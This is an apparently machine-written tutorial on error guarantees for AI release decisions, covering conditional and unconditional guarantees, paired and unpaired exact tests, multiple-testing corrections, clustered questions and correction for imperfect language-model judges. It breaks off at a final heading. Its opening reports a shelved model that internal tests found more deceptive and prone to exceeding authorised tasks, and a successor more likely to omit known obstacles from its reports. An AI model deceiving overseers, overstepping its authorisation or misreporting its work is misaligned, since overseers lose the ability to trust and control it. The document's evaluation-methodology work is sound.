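# Conditional and unconditional error guarantees for release decisions made with a fixed evaluation procedure

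## What an error guarantee for a release decision promises

Before releasing an AI model, a developer normally tests it and uses the results to decide whether to go ahead. An error guarantee for that decision is a limit, stated in advance, on how often the testing procedure leads to a wrong decision. For instance, a developer might claim that its tests let an unsafe model through at most 5% of the time. That rate could cover all the occasions on which anyone could have run the procedure, with fresh test questions and fresh human labels each time, or only occasions that share something particular with the current one, such as the same human labels. The error rate can be within 5% across all occasions but above 5% across the narrower set.

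In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorized to do. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. Nearly two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). In its system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, OpenAI wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known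 obstacles when reporting its work; the blogger thezvi quotes the passage in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. An outsider can judge these two decisions only by knowing what standard a model had to meet for release.

A measurement policy is the evaluation procedure a team writes down before the results come in. It specifies the tasks, the prompts, the sampling settings under which the model generates answers, the judge that grades them (often another language model, in a fixed version), the rubric, the method for combining grades into a score, the threshold and the statistical test. The release gate is the final rule, which uses the results to determine whether the team releases the candidate, the model proposed for release, or holds it back and keeps the incumbent, the model now in use. A false release is a decision to release a candidate that violates the stated requirement, and a false block is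 a decision to hold back one that meets it. Releasing a model that meets the stated requirement is therefore not a false release, even if the model proves harmful in a way the requirement doesn't cover.

### Which mistake the error rate counts

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that the tester keeps unless the evidence against it is strong. Rejecting a null that is true is a Type I error, and this is the error that a conventional 5% test limits. The evidence usually takes the form of a p-value, a number between 0 and 1 that is small when the data would be surprising under the null. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, give the exact condition: a p-value $p$ is valid if, whenever the null is true,

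$$\Pr(p \le t) \le t \quad \text{for every } t \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

A gate that rejects the null when $p \le 0.05$ makes a Type I error at most 5% of the time. The team's choice of null determines whether that error is a false release or a false block.

Suppose long use has shown that the incumbent fails on 5% of a certain kind of task, and a candidate must fail no more often than that. The team tests the candidate on 100 independently drawn tasks. The null hypothesis can be that the candidate is unsafe, meaning that it fails on 5% of tasks or more. If the true rate is exactly 5%, the chance of at most one failure is 3.7% and the chance of at most two is 11.8%, so a gate at the 5% level releases the candidate on zero or one failure and blocks it on two or more. The null hypothesis can instead be that the candidate is no worse than the incumbent. The team then needs strong evidence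 of harm to block the release. The gate releases the candidate with nine failures and blocks it only at ten or more, which a candidate with a true 5% rate would reach 2.8% of the time.

| Candidate's true failure rate | Chance of release, null "unsafe" | Chance of release, null "no worse" |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 3.7% | 97% |
| 8% | 0.2% | 72% |

Both gates meet their 5% error guarantee. The second still approves a candidate with an 8% failure rate nearly three times in four. This does not violate its guarantee, which covers only the blocking of good candidates. The first errs in the other direction, rejecting a candidate with a 2% failure rate, far better than required, three times in five. A non-inferiority test is a test of the null "unsafe" against an incumbent, with some tolerance allowed.

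"False alarm" is a common name for any Type I error, so its meaning depends on the null hypothesis. Zhang and colleagues use "false alarms" about safe models to mean false blocks. In Cho and Sun (2026), *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, the Type I error is a false release. They study automated workflows that draft an answer, check it and revise it until a stopping rule is met, then hand it over. Their null hypothesis is that the workflow cannot reliably solve its task, and handing over an answer counts as rejecting that null. They note that limiting the false-release rate is easy if nothing else is required, because a workflow that never releases anything has a rate of zero. Such a workflow also has zero power, which in their setting is the probability of releasing when a reliable solution is achievable.

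### Unconditional and conditional guarantees

Write $E$ for the error that the guarantee concerns, say the release of an unsafe candidate, and $X$ for something that could have come out differently, say the calibration set, the examples with trusted human labels that a team uses to measure its judge's errors or to set a threshold. An unconditional guarantee is

$$\Pr(E) \le \alpha,$$

where the probability averages over everything random in the procedure: which tasks the team drew, how the model happened to answer, and which examples landed in the calibration set. A conditional guarantee given $X$ is

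$$\Pr(E \mid X = x) \le \alpha \quad \text{for every value } x \text{ that can occur.}$$

Suppose a gate releases 1% of unsafe candidates with half of all possible calibration sets and 9% with the other half. Its unconditional error rate is $\tfrac12 \times 1\% + \tfrac12 \times 9\% = 5\%$, so it has an unconditional 5% guarantee. It has no conditional 5% guarantee given the calibration set, because the rate is 9% for half of the sets. Labels are expensive, so a team may well use one calibration set for many decisions. If that set is one with the 9% rate, the team should expect to release nine of the next hundred unsafe candidates, although the average would be five across many teams that each collected their own labels.

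A conditional guarantee always implies the unconditional one. Splitting the error probability by the value of $X$ gives

$$\Pr(E) = \sum_x \Pr(X = x)\,\Pr(E \mid X = x) \le \alpha \sum_x \Pr(X = x) = \alpha,$$

because an average of numbers that are all at most $\alpha$ is itself at most $\alpha$. (With a continuous $X$ an integral replaces the sum.) The reverse inference fails since an average can hide large values behind small ones, as the 9% hides behind the 1%. Zhang and colleagues use the valid direction in proving their main result. They hold fixed the development data, on which the team built and chose its candidate, show that the error probability is at most $\alpha$ whatever those data were, and then average over them. The guarantee they state is unconditional, and they warn that it is not a limit on the error given that an upgrade went out.

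Cho and Sun write their target as $\Pr(D = 1 \mid F = 0) \le \alpha$, where $D = 1$ means that the workflow releases and $F = 0$ means that the task is beyond it. Conditioning on $F = 0$ only restricts attention to cases where the null is true, as every Type I error rate does, so it does not by itself make the guarantee conditional in the sense used here. The guarantee is conditional when the limit also holds after conditioning on something more, such as the particular pool of reference examples the workflow uses.

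How far a real procedure can stray from its average is something one can work out for a test by Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*. Their question is whether a language model has memorised a given passage of its training data. They score the passage by how probable the model makes it, score $N$ control passages that were certainly not in the training data in the same way, and compute

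$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls scoring at least as high}}{N + 1}.$$

If three of 99 controls match or beat the passage, $p$ is 0.04. If the passage was never in the training data and the controls are a fair match for it, its score is one more draw from the same pool as theirs, equally likely to take any rank among the $N+1$ scores. With 99 controls, it lands in the top five of 100 with probability 5%. As Cooper and colleagues state, that probability covers the draw of the controls as well as the draw of the passage, and the guarantee does not hold conditionally on the controls a tester actually has.

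With 99 controls and a 5% target, the threshold is the fifth-highest control score. For a given set of controls, the true false-positive rate exceeds 9% exactly when at most four of them scored in the top 9% of their population. If the controls are independent and no scores tie, the binomial probability of this is 5%. By the same calculation, about 44% of control sets give a true rate above 5%. An unlucky set of controls can give a rate arbitrarily close to 100%, so this test can't provide a strict conditional guarantee below 100%. The closest alternative is a statement such as "at most 9%, for 95 control sets out of 100". Increasing the number of controls from 99 to 999 reduces the standard deviation of the true rate from about 2.2 percentage points to 0.7.

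Almost anything that varies can go behind the bar, and "conditional" says little until someone names the thing. Release decisions raise at least these candidates:

- The observed counts. A comparison of two models on the same tasks can take as given how many tasks the models disagreed on, and ask only how the disagreements split.
- The questions. If the test questions stay fixed, the remaining randomness lies in the models' answers and their grading, and the conclusion covers those questions alone.
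- The calibration set, as above.
- Selection. A team that tests ten candidates and puts forward the top scorer needs an error rate that holds given that this one won, since luck probably helped it win.
- Release. Users only ever meet models and answers that got through the gate, and what matters to them is how often those are bad. Cho and Sun call this the release-conditional failure rate and concede that it is difficult to control directly.
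- The past. When a team updates a model again and again, earlier results shape what it tests next, and the limit may have to hold given everything seen so far.
- The measurement policy. Every guarantee in this field conditions on it, usually without comment. A limit computed for one judge and one rubric does not carry over to a replacement.

### Several tests at once

Teams seldom run only one test. If a team tests 20 unsafe candidates, and each independently has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%, even though each test meets its 5% error guarantee.

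Two quantities describe errors over a whole set of tests. Let $R$ be the number of nulls the team rejects and $V$ the number it rejects wrongly. The familywise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one false rejection, $\Pr(V \ge 1)$. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false rejections among all rejections, counted as zero when there are none:

$$\text{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{V}{\max(R, 1)}\right].$$

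The share $V/R$ is at most 1 and is above zero only when there is a false rejection, so the FDR is at most the FWER. If every null is true, all rejections are false and the two rates are equal. A developer for whom a single bad release would be a disaster wants to limit the FWER. A developer that screens hundreds of low-stakes configurations may accept a small proportion of bad ones among those it adopts, and the FDR is then the natural rate to limit.

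The simplest way to control the FWER is the Bonferroni correction: with $m$ tests, run each at level $\alpha/m$. It rests on the union bound, the fact that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. If $A_i$ is a false rejection in test $i$, and $i$ runs over the tests whose null is true, then

$$\Pr\Big(\bigcup_i A_i\Big) \le \sum_i \Pr(A_i) \le m \cdot \frac{\alpha}{m} = \alpha.$$

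The tests need not be independent, which helps when all the candidates answer the same questions. The shares need not be equal either. In the version Zhang and colleagues use, the team sets a separate level for each candidate using development data, and the levels add up to at most $\alpha$. They simulated 100 synthetic candidates, all slightly worse than the tolerance allowed. A gate that tested each candidate without correction, and released any that passed, let through a harmful one in 97.5% of trials. Dividing $\alpha$ among the candidates reduced this to 3.0%.

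The correction reduces power. In the 100-task gate above, where the null hypothesis is that the candidate is unsafe, a candidate that passes every task has a p-value of 0.6%. Correcting for 20 candidates lowers the threshold to 0.25%, so the gate cannot release any candidate. A candidate would have to pass 117 tasks without a failure to be released.

A limit on each test's error rate also does little to limit the share of errors among the positive findings. Cooper and colleagues prompted OLMo 2 32B, an open language model, with the beginnings of Wikipedia passages, and it reproduced the next ten tokens (words or pieces of words) exactly for 7.54% of passages from its training data. Their controls put the false-positive rate at 1.84%, so about 24% of the apparent extractions (1.84/7.54) were false positives. They add that their test does not by itself limit either the FWER or the FDR when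 someone applies it to many passages.

### What declaring the policy in advance secures

All of this arithmetic assumes that the team chose the test without looking at the results, as a valid p-value requires. If a team can grade the same outputs under five rubrics and report whichever one lets the candidate pass, the relevant probability is the chance that at least one of the five does, which is 23% for independent rubrics at 5% each. Similarly, a team that sees a p-value of 0.06 and then sets the level at 10% has no guarantee at 10% or any other level. For this reason, Cooper and colleagues require the tester to fix the level and the complete procedure independently of the scores.

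Zhang and colleagues turn the requirement into a protocol. Before certification begins, the team defines the slices (predefined parts of the evaluation, such as languages or user groups), the scores, the tolerances, the units of sampling and the error budget. The team may search freely on development data, since this doesn't use the final test data. If the candidate fails the gate, the incumbent stays and the attempt ends. Testing a repaired candidate requires new data or a plan for repeated testing that the team declared beforehand. This last rule is probably the hardest to follow, since a team that has just found out why its model failed will want to fix the problem and run the same test again.

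Declaring a policy does not make it good. A team can declare a lenient threshold, or a judge that scores confident prose above correct answers, and follow the policy exactly. Zhang and colleagues limit their guarantee to the specified scores, slices and evaluation distributions. They exclude individual predictions, slices nobody thought of and later shifts in use.

Cooper and colleagues describe a case where the criterion itself was at fault. An earlier method for detecting memorisation searched for a prompt that would make a model produce a target sentence, and counted the sentence as extracted if the prompt was shorter than the sentence. This rule is precise, and anyone could declare it in advance. The method succeeded on a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, and Cooper and colleagues reproduced that success with Llama 2 13B. But the same procedure also succeeded on a sentence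 of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson spoke in the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training data ended.

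## Comparing two models' passes and failures on the same tasks

Suppose a team has a sound release criterion and a measurement policy under which the incumbent and candidate models each attempt the same 100 tasks once. A checker marks every answer pass or fail. Both models pass 70 tasks, both fail 18, only the incumbent passes ten, and only the candidate passes two. The pass rates are therefore 80% for the incumbent and 72% for the candidate. The release gate tests the null hypothesis that the candidate is no worse than the incumbent, so a Type I error means blocking a candidate that is no worse.

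### Disagreements as coin flips

Let $b$ be the probability that the incumbent passes a task and the candidate fails it, and $c$ the probability of the reverse. Tasks that both models pass add equally to both pass rates, so the difference between the rates is $b - c$. If the rates are equal, then $b = c$, and when the models disagree on a task, the chance that the disagreement goes against the candidate is

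$$\frac{b}{b+c} = \frac12.$$

A task on which the models disagree is a discordant pair. Given $n$ discordant pairs from independent tasks, the number $K$ that go against the candidate behaves like the number of heads in $n$ flips of a fair coin:

$$\Pr(K \ge k \mid n) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\frac{1}{2^n}.$$

This is the exact version of a test that Quinn McNemar published in 1947. If ten of 12 pairs go against the candidate, the p-value is $(66 + 12 + 1)/4096 = 79/4096$, or about 0.019, and the gate blocks the candidate. If the candidate is better than the incumbent, each pair has a probability below one half of going against it, so the test also covers the wider null hypothesis that the candidate is no worse.

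If nine of 12 discordant pairs went against the candidate, the p-value would be 299/4096, or 7.3%. A nominal 5% test therefore blocks the candidate only at ten or more, and its true level given 12 discordant pairs is about 1.9%. With four discordant pairs, the probability that all four go against the candidate is 1/16, or 6.3%. The test can therefore never reject with four or fewer, so a candidate that breaks four tasks and fixes none always passes.

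The 5% limit holds for every possible number of discordant pairs, so the guarantee holds conditional on that number and therefore also unconditionally. If two equally good models disagree on 12% of tasks in the long run, the test's level over repeated draws of 100 tasks is about 2.6%. Meeting the limit for every number of pairs reduces the test's power. If three quarters of disagreements truly go against the candidate, the test on 12 pairs blocks it only 39% of the time.

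The coin is only fair when the null allows no tolerance. Suppose a team wants to limit false releases instead, and its null is that the candidate's pass rate is lower by $\delta$ or more. At the edge of that null, a discordant pair goes against the candidate with probability $\tfrac12 + \delta/(2(b+c))$, which depends on the unknown rate of disagreement. Conditioning on $n$ no longer removes the unknown. (Checking the tally after every task also needs a different method, the betting tests described under repeated updates and continuous checking.)

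The evidence of a regression lies in the direction of the disagreements, and a large number of them is not evidence by itself. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a clinical AI agent ten times on the same synthetic patient cases and compared its actions between runs. With nothing changed, the action differed in 8.7% of comparisons, and across six models the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Two copies of one model would therefore produce many discordant pairs, and a real change would add few more. If the probability of a pass on some task shifts by $\delta$, the expected disagreement on that task exceeds the average of the two models' disagreement with themselves by only $\delta^2$, so a shift of ten percentage points adds one percentage point of disagreement.

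### The mid-p value

The exact test is cautious because whole numbers of pairs leave few possible p-values. The mid-p value softens this by counting only half the probability of the result observed:

$$p_{\text{mid}} = \Pr(K > k \mid n) + \tfrac12 \Pr(K = k \mid n).$$

If the candidate loses nine of the 12 disagreements, the mid-p value is 189/4096, or 4.6%, so a mid-p gate blocks release at nine or more losses. In the case above, where three quarters of disagreements go against the candidate, power rises from 39% to 65%. But two equally good models produce nine or more losses out of 12 with probability 7.3%, so the gate no longer guarantees a conditional error rate of at most 5%.

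| Discordant pairs | Exact test blocks at | True level | Mid-p test blocks at | True level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | never | 0% | 4 | 6.3% |
| 7 | 7 | 0.8% | 6 | 6.3% |
| 10 | 9 | 1.1% | 8 | 5.5% |
| 12 | 10 | 1.9% | 9 | 7.3% |
| 13 | 10 | 4.6% | 10 | 4.6% |
| 20 | 15 | 2.1% | 14 | 5.8% |

The excesses and shortfalls largely cancel when averaged over the number of tasks on which the models disagree. With 100 tasks and a 12% rate of disagreement, the mid-p test's unconditional level is about 4.5%. There is no proof that this level always stays below 5%, so a team that uses the mid-p value gives up the conditional guarantee and has no proven unconditional guarantee either.

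To assess how much this matters in practice, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated the error rates of two-sided 5% tests by enumeration. They covered 9,595 scenarios, with 10 to 100 pairs and a wide range of pass rates. Besides the exact and mid-p tests, they also included McNemar's original test, which treats $(K - (n-K))/\sqrt{n}$ as a normal variable, and an exact unconditional test. The unconditional p-value is calculated over every table that $N$ tasks could produce, and is the largest probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one across all possible rates of disagreement.

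| Test | Mean Type I error | Highest Type I error | Scenarios above 5% | Pairs for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact conditional | 2.0% | 3.7% | none | 49 |
| Mid-p | 3.5% | 4.95% | none | 43 |
| Exact unconditional | 3.7% | 4.95% | none | 43 |
| Normal approximation | 4.3% | 5.4% | 29% | 42 |

The last column shows the average over several settings in which the models' pass rates differ by 25 percentage points. "Pairs" there means all tasks, including those on which the models agree. The mean error rates tend to be low because the grid contains many pass rates near 0% and 100%, where the models rarely disagree.

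Fagerland and colleagues advise against ever using the exact conditional test because they judge tests by the error rate averaged over the number of discordant pairs. A team that has promised to limit the error rate given the number of discordant pairs can't follow this advice. The mid-p test is nonetheless becoming a default for small evaluations. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) chose it as the automatic test in the software package evalstats for paired pass/fail data with 15 to 100 items, based on simulations.

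### When the two models answered different tasks

Sometimes the two models' results can't be paired. The incumbent's results may come from tasks the team has since retired, or each model may have served a separate group of users. The data then form a table with a row for each model and columns for passes and failures. If the models are equally good, they share an unknown pass rate, and the probability of any given table depends on that rate.

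R. A. Fisher's exact test removes the unknown rate by conditioning on the table's margins, meaning the number of tasks each model attempted and the total number of passes. If the models are equally good, every way of spreading the passes over the tasks is equally likely. With $n_1$ and $n_2$ tasks and $m$ passes in all,

$$\Pr(\text{model 1 has } x \text{ passes} \mid m) = \frac{\binom{n_1}{x}\binom{n_2}{m-x}}{\binom{n_1+n_2}{m}}.$$

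In *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables*, Choi, Blume and Dupont (2015) compare one success in ten with five in ten. The chance that the weaker group has at most one of the six successes is $(210 + 2520)/38760$, or 7.0%. They count 121 possible tables for two groups of ten, only seven of which have six successes in total. Fisher's test computes its p-value from those seven tables alone, and its actual error rate, like that of the exact McNemar test, is well below the nominal level.

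Barnard (1945), in *A New Test for 2 × 2 Tables*, proposed an alternative that leaves the total free. An unconditional exact test chooses a set of tables $R$ that lead to rejection so that

$$\max_{0 \le \pi \le 1} \Pr\nolimits_\pi(\text{table in } R) \le \alpha,$$

where $\pi$ is the common pass rate. Taking the worst case means that the limit holds whatever the true rate is. The condition does not determine which tables go into $R$ first, and different orderings give different tests.

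R. D. Boschloo's version, from 1970, orders the tables by their Fisher p-values. Fisher's test at 5% has an error rate of at most 5% for every total, and usually much less, so its overall error rate is below 5%. Boschloo's test raises the cutoff on the Fisher p-value until the worst-case error rate is as close to 5% as possible without exceeding it. It therefore rejects whenever Fisher's test does, and in some other cases too. *A computational method for type I error rate control* (2025) extends the method to trials that shift patients towards the better treatment as results come in, and gives conditions under which the gain in power carries over.

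With five tasks per model and a one-sided 5% level, Fisher's test blocks the candidate only if the incumbent leads by 5 passes to 0, 4 to 0 or 5 to 1. Equally good models produce one of these results at most 1.1% of the time, whatever their pass rate. Boschloo's test also blocks the candidate at 3 to 0 and 5 to 2, which raises that maximum to 3.1%. Blocking at 4 to 1 as well would raise it to 5.5%, above the 5% limit. If the incumbent truly passes 90% of tasks and the candidate 30%, Fisher's test blocks the candidate 37% of the time and Boschloo's test 56%.

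*Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* (2019) also found that unconditional tests have more power than Fisher's exact test, comparing them across a 99 by 99 grid of true rates. Ordering the tables by the one-sided Fisher mid-p value generally gave more power than ordering them by the usual standardised difference.

### The dispute over conditioning

If Boschloo's test has the same nominal level and more power, it is not obvious why anyone should still use Fisher's. Yates (1984), in *Tests of Significance for 2 × 2 Contingency Tables*, gave the classic defence of conditioning, and much of it turns on a very small example of Barnard's. Take two samples of three, with all successes in one and none in the other. Barnard argued that this table has probability $\pi^3(1-\pi)^3$, which is at most 1/64. Fisher's test gives it 1/20. Yates accepted both numbers and split the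 smaller one in two:

$$\frac{1}{64} = \frac{20}{64} \times \frac{1}{20}.$$

The factor 20/64 is the probability that six observations contain three successes in total. Yates held that this total gives no evidence on whether the two samples differ, although it affects how precisely a difference can be measured. He therefore thought that its probability should not enter the p-value.

He also illustrated the point with a bet that, when five cards are dealt from each of two packs, the first hand will hold at least three more red cards than the second. The bet wins about 5.5% of the time overall. Someone who learns the total number of red cards before betting can do better by replacing the 5.5% with the probability for that total, which is 10.3% when the total is five, 8.3% when it is three or seven, 2.4% when it is four or six, and zero otherwise.

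A further argument comes from randomised trials. If a serum has no effect, the same people fall ill whoever receives it, so the number of cases is fixed in advance and only the random assignment varies. The analogy with models is imperfect because it would require two equally good models to pass exactly the same tasks, and even a single agent tested by Bellibatlu and colleagues did not always get the same result when it repeated a task.

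Followers of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson object that a 5% test should reject true nulls 5% of the time in repeated sampling from the same populations. They argue that the total would vary between samples, so the design doesn't justify holding it fixed. Yates saw this as the real disagreement and rejected the premise. He also rejected the habit of using fixed 5% levels, which he blamed for much of the complaint that the conditional test is too cautious. Barnard later changed sides, and Fisher reported in 1956 that Barnard had "frankly avowed" in 1949 that only samples matching the observed margins should count.

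Opponents also object that the total carries some information about the difference. Choi and colleagues found that it carries almost none when the groups are equal in size, and slightly more when they are not. With ten observations per group and four successes in total, for example, the possible splits favour either group symmetrically. Choi and colleagues attribute the differing p-values to the small number of possible tables and prefer to report likelihood ratios, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. *Conditional and Unconditional Tests (and Sample Size) Based on Multiple Comparisons* cites a much larger loss of information, up to 26%. The size of the true difference may explain part of this discrepancy, since Choi and colleagues describe an earlier analysis in which the loss is zero when there is no true difference and grows with the difference.

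The case for conditioning is stronger with paired tasks. The number of discordant pairs (tasks that one model passes and the other fails) depends only on $b + c$, and their split between the models depends only on $b/(b+c)$. These two quantities can vary separately, so the number of discordant pairs alone gives no information about which model passes more of these tasks.

The choice between a conditional and an unconditional test for a release gate should depend on whether anyone can act on the number of discordant pairs. A team often knows how many outputs differ before it knows which are right. Someone who wanted a candidate blocked could then call for a mid-p test only when there were 12 discordant pairs, and would block equally good candidates 7.3% of the time. The exact conditional test stays within its error limit even in that case. If the policy fixes the number of tasks and the team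 runs the gate whatever the count, nobody is in the position of Yates's informed gambler, and the extra power of an unconditional test has little drawback.

### These questions, or questions like them

The same 200 answers can support two different claims. The first is that the candidate would pass fewer of these 100 tasks than the other model if both attempted them many more times. The second is that it would pass fewer in the wider population of tasks from which these came. For the second claim, both the tasks and the answers are samples.

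Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, sets out a model by Evan Miller that separates the two sources of variation. A model's score on a question is its average score on that question plus noise. Let $D$ be the candidate's score minus the incumbent's on a randomly drawn question $Q$. The law of total variance gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(D \mid Q)]}_{W} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[D \mid Q])}_{B}.$$

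$W$ is the noise from run to run on a given question, and $B$ measures how much the true difference between the models varies across questions. With $n$ independent questions and $r$ answers per question from each model, the standard error of the average difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{W}{nr}} \ \text{ for these questions,} \qquad \sqrt{\frac{B + W/r}{n}} \ \text{ for questions like them.}$$

Suppose that on 56 of 100 questions the incumbent passes 80% of the time and the candidate 50%, and on the other 44 the rates are reversed. The candidate's average pass rate is then 3.6 percentage points lower. The noise is the same on every question, so $W = 0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.41$. The other term is $B = 0.3^2 - 0.036^2 \approx 0.089$.

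| Answers per question | Standard error, these questions | Standard error, questions like them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 points | 7.1 points |
| 20 | 1.4 points | 3.3 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 3.0 points |

With 20 answers per question, an observed drop of 3.6 points is about 2.5 standard errors for these questions, with a one-sided p-value of 0.6%. For the population they were drawn from, it is 1.1 standard errors, with a p-value of 14%. Both results are correct. The candidate is worse on this set, but a split of 56 to 44 could easily come from chance in which questions were drawn, and rerunning the same questions can't rule that out.

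The exact McNemar test can support either claim, with a different null for each. If the tasks are independent draws from a population, the null is that both models have the same pass rate across that population. If the tasks are fixed, the test is exact under the null that both models have the same chance of passing each task. Bellibatlu and colleagues make this point for one answer per case, where each disagreement is equally likely to favor either model under that null. They also warn that opposing effects can cancel. If a candidate gains on half the tasks and loses as much on the rest, the test will usually not reject the null.

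The first kind of claim is appropriate when customers depend on the specific tasks in the set. The second is appropriate when a benchmark stands in for future use, but then the team should be able to say what population the questions came from and how it drew them. Many benchmarks are collections of whatever questions were available, and a standard error doesn't cover the difference between such a collection and real use.

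Prompt wording raises the same choice. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) classifies each factor in an evaluation as fixed or random and estimates how much each random factor contributes to the error. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge benchmark, the ordinary standard error from a single configuration was 57% smaller than one that also accounted for the choice of prompt and of model tested. Adding questions does not reduce the error that comes from the choice of prompt. A gate whose measurement policy fixes the prompt can leave that error out, because its guarantee covers only that prompt.

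### Questions that come in groups

All the formulas so far treat questions as independent draws. But benchmarks often contain several questions about one passage, or one problem translated into many languages, and a model that misreads a passage may get all of its questions wrong. Suppose the 12 discordant pairs come from four passages with three questions each, and the same model always wins all three questions on a passage. If the candidate loses all 12, the one-sided exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 1/4096. Only the four passages are independent, however, so the correct p-value is 1/16.

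Clustered standard errors correct for this. Write $d_i$ for the difference between the models' scores on question $i$ and $\bar d$ for the average. The squared standard error gains a term for every two questions that share a cluster:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2 = \text{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{\text{clusters}}\ \sum_{i \ne j} (d_i - \bar d)(d_j - \bar d),$$

where $i$ and $j$ run over the questions in one cluster. If related questions tend to favour the same model, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. With clusters of equal size $m$ and a correlation $\rho$ between differences in the same cluster, the variance increases by a factor of about $1 + (m-1)\rho$. For ten questions per passage and a correlation of 0.2, that factor is 2.8, so 100 questions carry about as much information as 36 independent ones.

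In simulations of a single model's score, Mandujano Reyes found that clustering raised the standard error by factors of about 1.4, 1.6 and 2.1 as the clusters became larger or more strongly correlated. He reports that Miller found factors of up to three on real reading-comprehension and translated mathematics benchmarks. Pairing two models' results by question lowers the standard error of the difference between their scores, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. When Mandujano Reyes compared six small open models on 1,497 questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, allowing for the shared questions lowered the standard error of a difference from 1.57 to 1.30 percentage points.

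For an exact test, the team can use passages as the unit instead of questions. It counts the passages on which the candidate lost more questions than it gained, and treats each passage with a net winner as one coin flip. This is valid if, under the null, swapping the two models' results on a passage would leave the probabilities unchanged. It makes $n$ much smaller, and with four passages or fewer the gate can never block the candidate. A claim about these questions alone does not need a correction for grouping, as long as the models answer each question in a separate run, because the grouping then affects only which questions the team drew.

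## Certifying a model with an imperfect automated judge

The tests above assume that every pass or fail mark is correct. On open-ended tasks, only careful human readers can supply correct marks, and a team can seldom afford more than a few hundred. A language model judge can mark 10,000 answers cheaply, but it makes mistakes, and marking more answers doesn't average them out. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) use a small human-labelled set to estimate the judge's error rates and a large judge-labelled set to estimate the model's failure rate. Their null hypothesis is that the model's true failure rate is at or above a stated limit, so a Type I error is a false release.

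### From judged failures to true failures

Two rates describe the judge. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the probability that it flags an answer that really is a failure, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the probability that it flags an acceptable one. If the model truly fails on a share $r$ of tasks, the judge flags a share

$$j = r\cdot\text{TPR} + (1-r)\cdot\text{FPR} = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,r.$$

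Suppose the judge catches 70% of failures and flags 2% of acceptable answers. A model that fails on 30% of tasks appears to fail on 22.4%. If the limit on the failure rate is 25% and the team takes 10,000 verdicts at face value, it will certify this model almost every time. A model that fails on 1% of tasks appears to fail on 2.7%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a general pattern in which an uncorrected judge makes weak models look better than they are and strong models look worse.

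If the team knows both rates, it can undo the distortion with

$$r = \frac{j - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

This requires the TPR to exceed the FPR. A judge that flags good and bad answers equally often gives no information about $r$.

### The corrected threshold

A limit $r_0$ on the true failure rate corresponds to a limit $j_0 = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,r_0$ on the judged rate. The team only has estimates of TPR and FPR, so the threshold has to allow for errors in them as well as for chance in the large judge-labelled sample. For example, a team testing a 25% limit at the 5% level might estimate TPR and FPR from 200 human-labelled answers and the judged rate from 10,000 judge-labelled ones.

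1. People mark the 200 answers and find $n_1 = 40$ failures and $n_0 = 160$ acceptable answers.
2. The judge marks the same 200 answers. It flags 36 of the 40 failures and eight of the 160 acceptable answers, so the estimates are $\widehat{\text{TPR}} = 0.90$ and $\widehat{\text{FPR}} = 0.05$.
3. The estimated limit on the judged rate is $\hat\jmath_0 = 0.05 + 0.85 \times 0.25 = 0.2625$.
4. The variance has three parts, one for the large sample of size $n_J$ and one for each estimated rate:

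$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{\hat\jmath_0(1-\hat\jmath_0)}{n_J} + r_0^2\,\frac{\widehat{\text{TPR}}(1-\widehat{\text{TPR}})}{n_1} + (1-r_0)^2\,\frac{\widehat{\text{FPR}}(1-\widehat{\text{FPR}})}{n_0}.$$

5. The team certifies the model if the judge flags a share below $c = \hat\jmath_0 - 1.645\,\hat\sigma$, where 1.645 is the normal value for a one-sided 5% test.

The three parts of the variance are $19 \times 10^{-6}$, $141 \times 10^{-6}$ and $167 \times 10^{-6}$, so $\hat\sigma = 0.0181$ and $c = 23.3\%$. The last two parts come from the 200 human labels and make up 94% of the variance, so another 10,000 verdicts from the judge would barely change the threshold.

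Suppose the judge flags 22% of the 10,000 answers. The corrected failure rate is then 20%, and the team certifies the model. People also found failures in 20% of the answers they labeled, or 40 of 200, but an exact binomial test on those labels alone allows at most 39 failures and would not have certified it. If the true failure rate is 20%, the corrected test certifies the model about 76% of the time, compared with 47% for the test on human labels alone.

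### What the theorem holds fixed

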